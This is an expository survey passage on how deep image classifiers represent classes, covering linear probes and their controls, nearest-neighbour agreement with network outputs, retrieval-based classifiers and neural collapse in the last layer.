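The mechanism also seems to apply beyond classification. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes training diffusion models, which learn to generate new data, on the Random Hierarchy Model. With a moderate number of training examples, the models generated strings that were consistent locally but not as a whole. Learning all the rules took about *m*^(*L*+1) examples, which is again 4,096 for *m* = 8 and *L* = 3. The diffusion models learned the low-level rules first, whereas the classifiers learned all levels at about the same training set size.

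### Applying the formula to CIFAR-10

Cagnetta and colleagues used their formula to roughly estimate how many photographs a network needs to learn CIFAR-10. With ten classes, three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature, *n*_c *m*^*L* lies between about 10³ and 3 × 10⁴. They compared this estimate with the test error of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and found that it was of the right order of magnitude.

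This agreement is weak evidence, because nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in photographs. With the same range of synonyms, the formula gives 250 to 2,250 examples for two levels and 6,250 to about 506,000 for four. This range is so wide that the formula would be hard to contradict with a training set of 50,000 images.

Measuring synonymic sensitivity on real images would be a much better test. The theory predicts that a network becomes more accurate as it becomes less sensitive to exchanges of equivalent parts, such as one style of car door for another. Tomasini and Wyart note that no procedure exists for exchanging such parts at a chosen scale in a photograph. They suggest using diffusion models, which can change an image's fine details or its larger parts depending on how much noise the user adds before the model reconstructs it.

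## Reading the class from each layer with linear probes and nearest neighbours

Real photographs come with class labels but no known hierarchy of parts, so researchers can measure how easily a simple classifier, mostly a linear probe or *k*-NN, finds the class in each layer's representation. If a network builds its features in stages, both classifiers should become more accurate with depth. If it works by distance to examples in a learned space, the *k*-NN vote in some layer should also match the network's predictions, including its errors.

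### How linear probes work

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, freeze a trained network and record the representation **h** that one layer produces for each training image. They then train a new classifier, called a probe, which computes class probabilities as softmax(*W***h** + **b**). Training adjusts only *W* and **b**, and Alain and Bengio compare the probe to a thermometer because it does not change the network. Fitting a probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a high error reflects the layer rather than an unlucky training run. Finally, they measure the probe's error on images not used to train it.

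They applied this to ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. They averaged each channel over all image positions to keep the probes small.

| Where the probe reads | Numbers per image after averaging | Error on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 99% |
| Block 1 | 256 | 94% |
| Block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 77% |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
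| Block 14 | 2,048 | 41% |
| Block 16 (last) | 2,048 | 31% |

The deeper probes have more inputs, which could explain part of the improvement. But doubling the number of inputs between blocks 7 and 8 did not lower the error, while the error fell by 26 points between blocks 8 and 13, where the probes have the same number of inputs. Most of that drop must come from what the layers compute.

A layer cannot contain more information about the label than the image does, because it computes everything from the image. Probes measure whether a simple classifier can use that information. Suppose images have two pixels, each black (0) or white (1), and the class depends on whether the pixels match. No weighted sum of the two pixels separates the classes. A layer that computes the absolute difference between the pixels outputs 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, so a linear probe on that layer classifies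 every image correctly. The layer still loses information, because it no longer distinguishes two black pixels from two white ones.

Training optimizes linear separability directly only at the last layer, so the steady improvement in probe accuracy across earlier layers is a by-product. Some of this improvement occurs even without training. In a small convolutional network for MNIST with random weights, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, and the first non-linear step contributed most. A rise in probe accuracy is therefore evidence of learned features only if it exceeds the rise in an untrained network of the same design.

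### Objections to probes and the controls they led to

Probes have their own weights, so a probe may learn the task instead of revealing what the representation contains. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with the language model ELMo. The real task was to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, every word got a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which tag belonged to which word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

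A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with its own hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its extra 0.1 points on the real task may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer but more selective on its second. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity leaves open whether the probe used relevant structure or spurious features, so it does not prove that a property is absent.

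*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a control task measures only the probe. A representation that identifies each word precisely makes any random assignment of tags to words easier to learn, so a high control score may partly reflect the representation. Control tasks also transfer poorly to photographs. They work for words because the same words recur in the test data, but a random label given to one photograph doesn't help a probe predict the label of a different one. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that it is unclear how to apply control tasks even to whole sentences.

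For images, an untrained network is often the more practical control. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) used linear probes to predict how far the parts of indoor scenes were from the camera. In a vision transformer with random weights, the probe's average error was about 0.11 at every layer. The paper attributes this to position, since the bottom of an indoor photograph usually shows something close. In the pretrained transformer, the error was lowest in layers 5 to 8, where it was 23% below the untrained level, and only that difference is evidence of learned features. The linear probe, with 769 weights, also beat a probe with 197,000, probably because the larger one overfitted.

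Another control measures how complicated the probe has to be. Belinkov describes a method by Voita and Titov that computes the length of the shortest code for transmitting the labels to someone who already has the representations. A probe that needs many examples or intricate weights produces a longer code than one that doesn't, even if both reach the same final accuracy.

None of these controls shows whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained language models on data in which a chosen property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations. Similarly, a probe might be able to predict the brightness of the background from the representations of a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, although brightness has no effect on the network's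 labels. Even when a probe finds the class itself in a middle layer, the later layers may rely on other directions in that representation. Testing this requires changing the representation and observing the output.

### Probe results on recent image models

Probe accuracy does not always rise all the way to the last layer. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) took a vision transformer with 86 million weights, pretrained on a large version of ImageNet, and probed it on 11 other image datasets. When they trained the network further on each dataset before probing, the final layers gave the best probes. Without this extra training, the best layer depended on how much the new images differed from the pretraining images. For CIFAR-10 images with added speckle noise, for example, intermediate layers beat the final ones. They suggest that layers close to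 the output specialise in the task the network was trained on.

In another, much larger study, from November 2026, Odonnat and colleagues ran nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision transformers with between 22 million and 7 billion weights. A transformer layer performs several operations in sequence, and the team probed the result of each, not just the layer's final output. Probing the best position beat probing the last layer's output, the usual choice, by up to ten percentage points. The gain was largest for unfamiliar kinds of image. For DINOv2, a widely used model trained on unlabelled images, it was 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.4 on Quickdraw, a collection of simple line drawings.

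These gains are upper bounds, because the team picked the best position for each dataset by its test accuracy. The position that was best most often, in 65% of cases, also usually produces more numbers than the layer's output, which gives the probe more weights to fit. Always probing that position in the last layer, without searching for the best one, recovered 42% of the gain on average.

The training task also affects which layer gives the best probe accuracy. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) placed probes for texture classes at an early, a middle and a deep layer of several models. Accuracy peaked at the deepest layer in every model except iGPT, where it peaked in the middle. The paper attributes this to iGPT's training as an autoencoder, a model that reproduces its input.

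These results fit the hierarchy account if "what does not matter" means what does not matter for the original training task. A layer that discards fine strokes because they rarely help identify an object in a photograph will do worse on line drawings.

### Nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer

Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, used *k*-NN instead of a linear probe and compared its labels with the network's own. They trained three networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: Wide-ResNet 28-10, a deep convolutional network; LeNet, a much smaller one; and MLP-640, which has a single hidden layer. They ran *k*-NN with *k* = 30 on the last hidden layer, which represents an image as 640 numbers in all three networks.

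In the deep network, the vote matched the top softmax label on 99.98% of test images for MNIST, 99.71% for CIFAR-10 and 98.1% for CIFAR-100. Agreement increased during training and was lower for the shallow network. On CIFAR-100, the gap between training and test error for MLP-640 was 2.6 points with softmax and 5.3 with *k*-NN, while for Wide-ResNet it was 21.1 points with both.

The accuracy of the vote in Wide-ResNet hardly depended on *k*:

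| Rule applied to the last hidden layer | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own softmax | 95.22% | 78.99% |
| *k*-NN, *k* = 1 | 95.23% | 78.91% |
| *k*-NN, *k* = 30 | 95.23% | 78.98% |
| *k*-NN, *k* = 1,000 | 95.22% | 74.66% |

The only clear drop occurs because CIFAR-100 has just 500 training images per class, so at least half of any 1,000 neighbours belong to the wrong class.

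*k*-NN in this layer predicts the network's outputs very accurately, agreeing with the network on 99.71% of the 10,000 test images. Some of this agreement is automatic, because two classifiers that are each right on 95.2% of images must agree on at least 90.4%. But the network makes about 478 mistakes and the two disagree on only about 29 images, so *k*-NN must give the same wrong label for at least 449 of those mistakes.

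Cohen and colleagues tested the earlier layers of Wide-ResNet in the same way. The accuracy of *k*-NN rose gradually along the network, and so did the accuracy of two linear classifiers, logistic regression and the support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The network therefore builds up a useful measure of distance over many layers, as the hierarchy account predicts.

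Cohen and colleagues made the stronger claim that the network's predictions are "based on a k-NN search" in the learned space. For CIFAR-10, the last layer computes ten weighted sums using 6,410 constants. It does not search the 50,000 training images, which would require the 32 million numbers that represent them. They suggested that training stores the information about neighbours in the network's weights, so that the network approximates the search without carrying it out. High agreement between the network and the k-NN vote is consistent with that idea, but also with many others.

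### Why tight clusters make different rules agree

Agreement between two rules is informative only if other reasonable rules would have disagreed. A toy example in which each image is represented by one number shows when rules disagree. Class A has stored examples at 0, 1 and 2, class B has them at 9, 10 and 11, and the new image is at 7. The table gives the label from four rules, first for these examples and then after moving one class A example from 2 to 8.

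| Rule | A at 0, 1, 2 | A at 0, 1, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest single example | B | A |
| Vote of the three nearest | B | B |
| Nearest class average | B | B |
| Boundary halfway between the closest examples of A and B | B | A |

When both classes form compact groups, all four rules return B, so we can't tell from the label which rule produced it. When one class is spread out, two rules return B and two return the other class. The rules also agree on compact classes in 640 dimensions. Suppose every example lies within distance 1 of its class centre, the centres are 10 apart, and a new image falls within 3 of one centre. Then every example of that class is at most 4 away from the image, and every other example is at least 6 away. A vote among the k nearest neighbours therefore returns that class, provided k is no larger than the number of examples in it, and so does choosing the nearest centre.

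Training on labels tends to produce such clusters in the last hidden layer. Cohen and colleagues scaled every representation in that layer to length 1, which they report improves clustering. Equal lengths also make a weighted sum behave more like a distance rule.

In their own experiments, logistic regression and the support vector machine, fitted to the same representations, matched the network's labels with very high probability, as *k*-NN did. These results therefore support calling the network a support vector machine as much as they support calling it a *k*-NN classifier. The network's last layer is a linear classifier, which is enough to explain the match with linear rules.

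If tight clusters cause the agreement, *k*-NN and linear classifiers should differ more on representations learned without labels. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2021) provide data to check this in *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification*. They froze 11 networks and scored both kinds of classifier on ImageNet. Four of the networks had learned from labels. The other seven were self-supervised, meaning they had learned from the images alone, for example by giving similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph.

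| Frozen network | Trained with labels? | *k*-NN | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | yes | 72.65% | 76.01% |
| ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer | yes | 80.25% | 79.20% |
| Swin-T, a small vision transformer | yes | 80.06% | 80.98% |
| ResNet-50, trained by the DINO method | no | 68.40% | 74.38% |
| ViT-B/16, trained by the MoCo v3 method | no | 72.24% | 76.35% |

For the networks trained with labels, *k*-NN accuracy ranged from 3.4 points below the linear classifier's to 1.6 points above it. For the self-supervised networks, it was always lower, by 4.1 to 6.1 points. A four-point gap means the two classifiers label at least 4% of the images differently. Deep representations therefore do not always produce near-perfect agreement, which seems to depend on training that has already grouped the images of each class together.

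### Training on random labels

In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with randomly assigned labels, and the networks reached perfect accuracy on the training set. Because the labels are unrelated to the images, such a network memorises its training labels but does no better than chance on new images. If its predictions still match a nearest-neighbour vote, that match cannot explain why networks generalise.

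Cohen and colleagues changed their account of this case between versions. In the first, from May 2018, they reported that a Wide-ResNet trained on random labels still agreed closely with *k*-NN. Agreement was excellent on training and test images for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about 0.85 on test images for CIFAR-100. In the revised abstract, they state instead that the similarity to *k*-NN holds only when the network does not overfit.

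The revised text uses a different measure for this claim. Where the first text compared the labels that the two rules choose, the revised one compares all their class probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

*D* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the 30 neighbours that belong to class *i* and *q*ᵢ is the network's softmax probability for that class. During training on random labels, the divergence followed the same course on training and test images until the network had memorised the training set. After that it fell towards zero on the training images, but rose and levelled off on the test images. Similar splits appeared with true labels when the team forced the network to overfit by using fewer images, no augmentation and no weight decay.

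The two measures can give different results for the same image. Suppose the softmax probabilities are 0.999 for "cat" and 0.001 for "dog". If all 30 neighbours are cats, the divergence is 0.001. If 18 are cats and 12 are dogs, both rules still predict "cat", but the divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.999) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.001), or about 2.09.

The revised claim stands, but only in a narrow sense. Once a network has memorised its training set, its confidence no longer matches the mix of neighbours around a new image. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the two rules mostly choose the same label, as we would expect from the tight-cluster argument. Training on random labels groups images that share a label, however different they look, and both rules give a new image near one of these groups that group's label. Agreement on labels is therefore not evidence that the network has found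 a meaningful similarity.

*Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) disputes the comparison with *k*-NN altogether. It reports that networks have one way of learning but many ways of memorising the same training data, whereas the examples, *k* and the distance formula together determine a single *k*-NN classifier. This contrast holds for *k*-NN in a fixed space such as pixel space, but is less clear in a learned space, because each training run produces its own representations and so its own neighbours.

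Cohen and colleagues also found that, with random labels, simple classifiers could recover the training labels only from the last layers. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) gave random labels to 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images and took votes of the 30 nearest neighbours at successive layers of VGG16. In the earlier layers, the votes tended to put a mislabelled image in its original class, which matched its appearance, but in later layers they switched to the random label. So the early layers group images by visible features that many images share, and the late layers move individual images to fit their labels.

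### Where the vote and the network disagree

Baldock and colleagues define an image's prediction depth as the earliest layer from which the nearest-neighbour vote always matches the network's final label. Prediction depth was low for visually typical images and high for mislabelled or confusing ones. The predicted labels of images with a high prediction depth also varied more when the team retrained the network on different subsets of the data. The layer at which neighbours start to predict the output therefore differs between images, which a single figure for agreement in the last layer does not show.

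For 100 selected CIFAR-10 images, a *k*-NN vote in layer 4 of a ResNet18 was right 98% of the time, while the full network was right only 25% of the time. Much of this gap comes from how the images were selected. Baldock and colleagues picked images whose votes settled early when the image was in the training set but late when it was not. Votes in early layers therefore already favoured the correct class, and later layers changed the prediction. The result shows that a network's output can differ from the vote in its middle layers, but using this to correct predictions on new images would require a way to recognise such cases in advance.

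Orhan (2018), in *A Simple Cache Model for Image Recognition*, turned the comparison into a classifier. The cache stores the representations of training images with their labels. To classify a new image, it adds up the stored labels, weighting each by exp(θ × the dot product of the new image's representation and the stored one), where θ sets how strongly the closest examples dominate. Orhan tested the cache alone, the network alone, and a weighted average of their predictions.

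| Network and data | Network alone: error | Cache alone: error | Both combined: error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 7.74% | 11.13% | 7.01% |
| DenseNet100, CIFAR-10 | 5.08% | 7.44% | 4.92% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 30.98% | 41.24% | 30.42% |

Adding the cache improved accuracy, which means that the stored examples supplied information missing from the output. It would have changed nothing if these networks already worked by looking up neighbours in those layers. The cache helped most when it used layers close to the output. At the output itself, it only matched the network's accuracy. The figures for the cache alone somewhat understate how well it can do, because Orhan chose the layers to suit the combination of cache and network and, for ImageNet, stored only about a fifth of the training images. Jia and colleagues found the same benefit from combining a neighbour vote with a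 linear classifier for all 11 of their frozen networks.

### Classifiers that store their examples

Self-supervised networks don't output classes, so a user has to add a classifier, for example one based on retrieval. Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, built such a system with DINOv2 as the frozen encoder, which turns images into representations. The memory holds one representation and one label for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. To classify a new image, the system finds the stored representations at the smallest angle to the new one and adds up their labels, weighting each by 1/(2 + rank) so that closer neighbours count for more.

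| Method on ImageNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 with standard *k*-NN | 83.5% |
| DINOv2 with rank-based weights | 83.6% |
| DINOv2 with a linear probe | 86.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash without neighbours | 69.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash with 50 labelled neighbours from DINOv2 | 88.5% |

The best result came from giving the 50 nearest neighbours and their labels to Gemini, a general vision-language model, and asking it to label the new image. Gemini gained 19 points from the neighbours, so they contain more information about the class than a simple vote extracts. The linear probe also beat the vote, by almost three points, without comparing the image with individual examples.

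This system fits the distance account by design, because its final step is a comparison with stored examples. But much of its accuracy comes from the encoder. It reached 59% with only one stored image per class, a thousand in total. A better encoder can also partly make up for having fewer stored images. The smallest DINOv2 model with 1.28 million stored images had similar accuracy to a medium one with about 150,000 and a large one with about 70,000.

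### What editing the memory changes

An ordinary classifier has to be retrained to learn a new class. Geirhos and colleagues instead added labelled images of 64 new classes to the memory without changing the encoder. The system then correctly labelled about 87% of test images from the new classes, and its accuracy on the original thousand classes changed by no more than 0.04 points.

Users can also remove examples or reduce their influence. Geirhos and colleagues classified each training image by its neighbours and counted how often each stored image contributed to a mistake. Giving unreliable images less weight raised accuracy from 83.6% to 84.1%. Deleting an image immediately removes all its influence on the vote, which is very hard to do when that influence is spread over millions of weights.

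Deleting an image from the memory does not change the encoder, however. DINOv2's training data included ImageNet, so a deleted ImageNet photograph may still affect the representation of every new image. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that removing data remains difficult if the encoder learned from it. They recommend training the encoder on public images and keeping private ones only in the memory.

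Editing also does not change the distances between images. If the encoder gives two species of bird the same representation, no choice of stored labels can distinguish them. An encoder may also place images near those of related classes before the memory holds any example of their own class. In a test on 10,000 species of plants and animals, the team removed all examples of one species at a time. The system used neighbours from other species to assign 35.2% of the removed species' images to the correct genus, the group of closely related species.

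Enlarging the memory without changing the representation space helps much more on some unusual images than on others. On ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as art and cartoons, expanding the memory to the scale of a billion images raised accuracy from 62.8% to 73.7%, close to the linear probe's 74.4%. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen to be hard for classifiers, the same expansion raised accuracy only from 58.8% to 61.1%, while the linear probe reached 71.3%. The probe used the same encoder, so the representations contained useful information that the nearest-neighbour vote did not use, even with the larger memory. A linear classifier can give more weight to the directions that matter for the label, whereas this vote measures similarity in the same way for every class.

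## Distance to class averages in the last layer

Training on labels groups the images of each class into a tight cluster in the last hidden layer, where a vote among neighbours gives almost the same labels as the network. If the clusters are tight enough, one average point per class could replace all the stored examples. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training networks long after every training image was classified correctly. The clusters shrank towards single points in a symmetrical arrangement, and the networks' predictions increasingly matched the class with the nearest mean. Papyan, Han and Donoho called this process neural collapse.

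### The four properties

Let **h** be an image's representation in the last hidden layer. The network's score for class *c*, one of *C* classes, is **w**_c · **h** + *b*_c, where **w**_c is a weight vector and *b*_c is a constant. Let μ_c be the mean of **h** over the training images in class *c*, and let μ_G be the average of all the class means. The centred class mean is **m**_c = μ_c − μ_G. Neural collapse consists of four tendencies that strengthen as training continues.

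| Property | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | All training images of a class get the same representation | **h** → μ_c for every training image of class *c* |
| NC2 | The centred means have equal lengths and are spread as widely as possible | ‖**m**_c‖ − ‖**m**_c′‖ → 0 and cos(**m**_c, **m**_c′) → −1/(*C* − 1) for any two classes |
| NC3 | Each class's weight vector is proportional to its centred mean | **w**_c → α**m**_c, with the same α > 0 for all classes |
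| NC4 | The network chooses the class with the nearest mean | class with the highest **w**_c · **h** + *b*_c → class with the smallest ‖**h** − μ_c‖ |

The arrangement in NC2 is a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. Its angles follow from the centred means adding up to zero. If all *C* centred means have length *r* and every pair is separated by the same angle θ, the squared length of their sum is *Cr*² + *C*(*C* − 1)*r*² cos θ = 0, so cos θ = −1/(*C* − 1). The angle is 120 degrees for three classes (cosine −1/2) and about 96 degrees for ten (cosine −1/9). The class means are all equally far apart, so the mean for "cat" is as far from the mean for "dog" as from the mean for "truck".

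### How closely networks approached it

Papyan and colleagues trained three convolutional designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Within each dataset, every class had the same number of images, and they used no data augmentation. Training lasted 350 epochs, or 300 for ImageNet. For each pair of design and dataset, they tried 10 to 25 learning rates and analysed the model with the lowest final test error. They trained 480 models in all.

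To measure NC4, they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest training mean and measured how often the network chose a different class. This rate fell towards zero during training. The nearest-class-mean rule must therefore also repeat most of the network's mistakes. The ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified 10.6% of the test images.

Between the epoch when training error reached zero and the last epoch, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 pairs. The median gain over all pairs was 0.35 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 2.7 points for DenseNet on ImageNet. The gains coincided with collapse, but other effects of longer training could also have caused them.

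### Why the scores and the distances choose the same class

Write **g** = **h** − μ_G for the centred representation of an image. Expanding the squared distance to a class mean gives

‖**h** − μ_c‖² = ‖**g** − **m**_c‖² = ‖**g**‖² − 2 **g** · **m**_c + ‖**m**_c‖².

The first term is the same for every class, and by NC2 so is the last. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest **g** · **m**_c. NC3 lets us write the network's score in the same terms:

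**w**_c · **h** + *b*_c = α **m**_c · **g** + (α **m**_c · μ_G + *b*_c).

If the part in brackets is the same for every class, the class with the largest **g** · **m**_c also has the highest score. Papyan and colleagues proved that the constants that minimize squared error, *b*_c = 1/*C* − α **m**_c · μ_G, meet this condition. With squared error, NC1 and NC2 imply NC3 and NC4. Papyan and colleagues also proved a similar result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

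Here is the comparison for three classes, with the global mean at zero, α = 1, no constants and a new image at (0.2, 0.5).

| Class | Centred mean | Score | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.53 | 2.36 |

Both rules predict B. If A's weight vector were twice as long, A's score would rise to 0.40 and the network would predict A, although B's mean would still be the nearest.

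The new image is not close to any of the three means. The algebra holds for any **h**, so the two rules can agree even on new images whose features have not collapsed.

The scores measure how much closer an image is to one mean than to the others, but not how close it is to any of them. An image exactly at A's mean has scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the softmax function turns into a 69% probability for A. An image at (10, 0) is nine units away from A's mean and even further from the other two, yet the network gives A a probability of almost 100%. Confidence also rose with distance in Bell and colleagues' kernel.

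With that qualification, the distance account fits a collapsed last layer well. Up to scale, the weights are the centred class means, so the network stores the points of comparison but no individual training images. Each training image affects the comparison only through its class average, as in psychologists' prototype models. However, NC3 equally supports the hierarchy account, in which the last layer adds up evidence from learned features, since both accounts describe the same arithmetic under collapse.

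### Why training leads to collapse

Most explanations use a simplified model called the "unconstrained features model", which *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) reviews. It assumes that the earlier layers can give any training image any last-layer representation, so the representations are treated as free variables that training adjusts directly, along with the last layer's weights. The loss is the cross-entropy plus penalties on the squared lengths of the weights and of the representations.

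NC1 follows from an averaging argument. Suppose two images of one class have the representations (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). Replacing both with their average, (1, 0), cannot raise their mean cross-entropy, because cross-entropy is convex in the representation. It also lowers each squared length from 1.25 to 1, so the total loss falls. At the optimum, all images of a class must therefore share one representation.

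For the simplex, Kothapalli describes a version of the training problem that limits the length of the network's output. With three classes and a maximum length of 1, the best output for the first class is (0.82, −0.41, −0.41), and the other two classes have the same numbers in a different order. The cosine between any two of these outputs is −1/2, as NC2 requires. Some limit on length is necessary because, once the network classifies every training image correctly, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up its outputs. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that the problem is well posed when the weights, features and constants are all penalized.

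In 2021 Zhu and colleagues proved that every global optimum of the penalised model is a collapsed solution. All other points where the gradient vanishes are saddles, from which some direction leads downhill, so gradient descent from a random start almost surely reaches collapse. Papyan and colleagues showed separately that if a little random noise displaces each representation from its class mean, and the means may not exceed a fixed length, arranging the means as a simplex minimises the chance of error as the noise shrinks. This argument does not establish that training will find the simplex.

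Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) point out in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that the simplified loss in these models does not depend on the input images, so the models predict the same collapse whatever the images show. Zhu and colleagues' experiment with random labels supported this prediction. The models explain how the last layer comes to compare images with class averages, but not why a new photograph of a dog ends up near the dog average.

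### The choice of optimiser

The simplified models also mostly ignore the rule that real training uses to update the weights. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used six optimisers to train two small convolutional networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. About 2,500 of their 3,888 runs reached at least 99% training accuracy.

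NC0 is a simple test of whether the last layer's weight vectors sum to zero. Collapse requires this because it makes the weight vectors proportional to the centred class means, which sum to zero. The softmax errors for each image sum to zero over the classes, so a step of plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the weight vectors unchanged. Only weight decay shrinks the sum, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ is the decay strength.

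Adam adds weight decay to the gradient before rescaling the step for each weight, while AdamW shrinks the weights separately. The table shows the run with the best alignment between weights and class means for each of three optimisers. Lower values indicate stronger collapse.

| Optimiser | Sum of weight vectors (NC0) | Spread within classes (NC1) | Deviation from a simplex (NC2) | Misalignment of weights and means (NC3) |
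|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.000015 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Adam | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | 8.09 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

AdamW produced the tightest clusters and the most regular simplex of the three optimisers, but its weights did not line up with the class means. ResNet-50 runs on ImageNet with AdamW also did not show full collapse. The evidence for transformers is weaker because Zhao and colleagues tested only a small one on CIFAR-10 and kept runs with training accuracy as low as 50%. The pattern they found there was less regular. Their proofs about Adam and AdamW cover only a simplified version of each optimiser, with the features held fixed.

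Whether a network has collapsed also depends partly on the definition, since none of these measures reaches exactly zero in practice. In 2025, Harun and colleagues reported collapse in networks trained with AdamW, with a misalignment of around 0.5, a value that Zhao and colleagues consider misleading.

NC4, the network's agreement with the nearest-class-mean rule, appeared whenever training accuracy approached 100%, whether or not NC1, NC2 and NC3 held. NC4 is therefore weak evidence of collapse, and networks trained with AdamW can still label images as the nearest-class-mean rule does. Full collapse was also not necessary for good accuracy. Gradually replacing AdamW's form of weight decay with Adam's improved the collapse measures but hardly changed validation accuracy.

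### Training images and new images

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) asked whether test images collapse too, and defined two versions of test collapse. In the strong version, every new image lands exactly on the mean of its correct class. This is unrealistic because such a network would be as accurate as any classifier can be, even after training on ten images. In the weak version, every new image lands on one of *C* points, which may belong to the wrong class.

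One study measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between classes for several convolutional networks on five datasets. The spread of the training images became very small in many cases, though not all. The test images did not collapse in any case, in either sense. When the CIFAR-10 training set was enlarged from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test images clustered more tightly and the training images less tightly at the end of training.

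Distance to a class mean means different things for training images and new images. In a collapsed network, a training image lies almost exactly at its class mean, so the distance gives little information beyond the image's label. The distance varies among new images and may reflect how typical an image looks or how well the network handles it.

Complete collapse of new images would also erase the differences between images in the same class. Suppose a network trained only to separate animals from objects mapped every image to one of two points. No classifier using those points could exceed 20% accuracy on ten finer classes, five of animals and five of objects. Hui and colleagues tested a milder case. They trained networks on two broad classes, saved them at different stages, and then trained them further on the finer classes. Networks whose training images had collapsed more did worse on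 the finer task, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Structure that remains inside a class

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, some networks' representations collapsed but kept information about an image beyond its class. This contradicts the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), which describes collapse as suppressing all such information. Yang and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. The representations collapsed into five clusters, as the theory predicts, but the images in each cluster still formed two small groups, one for each original class. These groups were still there after 1,000 epochs of training.

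The team then split each cluster in two without using the original labels, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. The classifier reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The team used the original labels only to match the ten groups to class names.

How much of the finer structure remains depends on the images and the architecture. When CIFAR-100's twenty official groups of related classes were used as labels, the representations of bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed together but were separate from those of buses, pickup trucks and trains. With the merged CIFAR-10 labels, the finer structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG.

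A class mean is therefore an incomplete summary of a collapsed class, although it is enough to choose among the training labels. The two groups inside "airplane or dog" are so close together, compared with their distance to other clusters, that their average represents both. Comparing individual examples inside the cluster could still tell airplanes from dogs. The network must have computed features that separate them, even though the training labels did not.

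### Many classes, related classes and rare classes

A regular simplex of *C* points needs at least *C* − 1 dimensions. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions, enough for ImageNet's thousand classes, but that of a ResNet-18 has only 512, which is too few. *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023) notes that most studies of the optimal arrangement assume enough dimensions. It also reports that changing which class occupies which corner of the simplex changes test accuracy, even when training accuracy is 100%. The simplex is the same in every case, so its geometry cannot fully explain how well a network generalises.

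The equal distances of the simplex also hide how classes are related. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, grouped ImageNet's classes into broad categories using WordNet, a database of word meanings, and used random groups of the same sizes as a control. Networks came close to their final accuracy on the broad categories within the first few epochs, and learned to separate the specific classes later. Distances between classes in the last layer reflected WordNet's categories from early in training until the terminal phase, so a network that stops training earlier can keep related classes close together. Hui and colleagues point out that models trained on huge collections often make less than one full pass through the data, so they never reach the terminal phase.

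*BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a large model of this less collapsed kind, trained to match photographs of organisms with text that gives their biological classification. Related species have similar text from the start, so training does not push the model to place all species at equal distances. The model still represents differences between individuals of one species, in directions at right angles to the differences between species.

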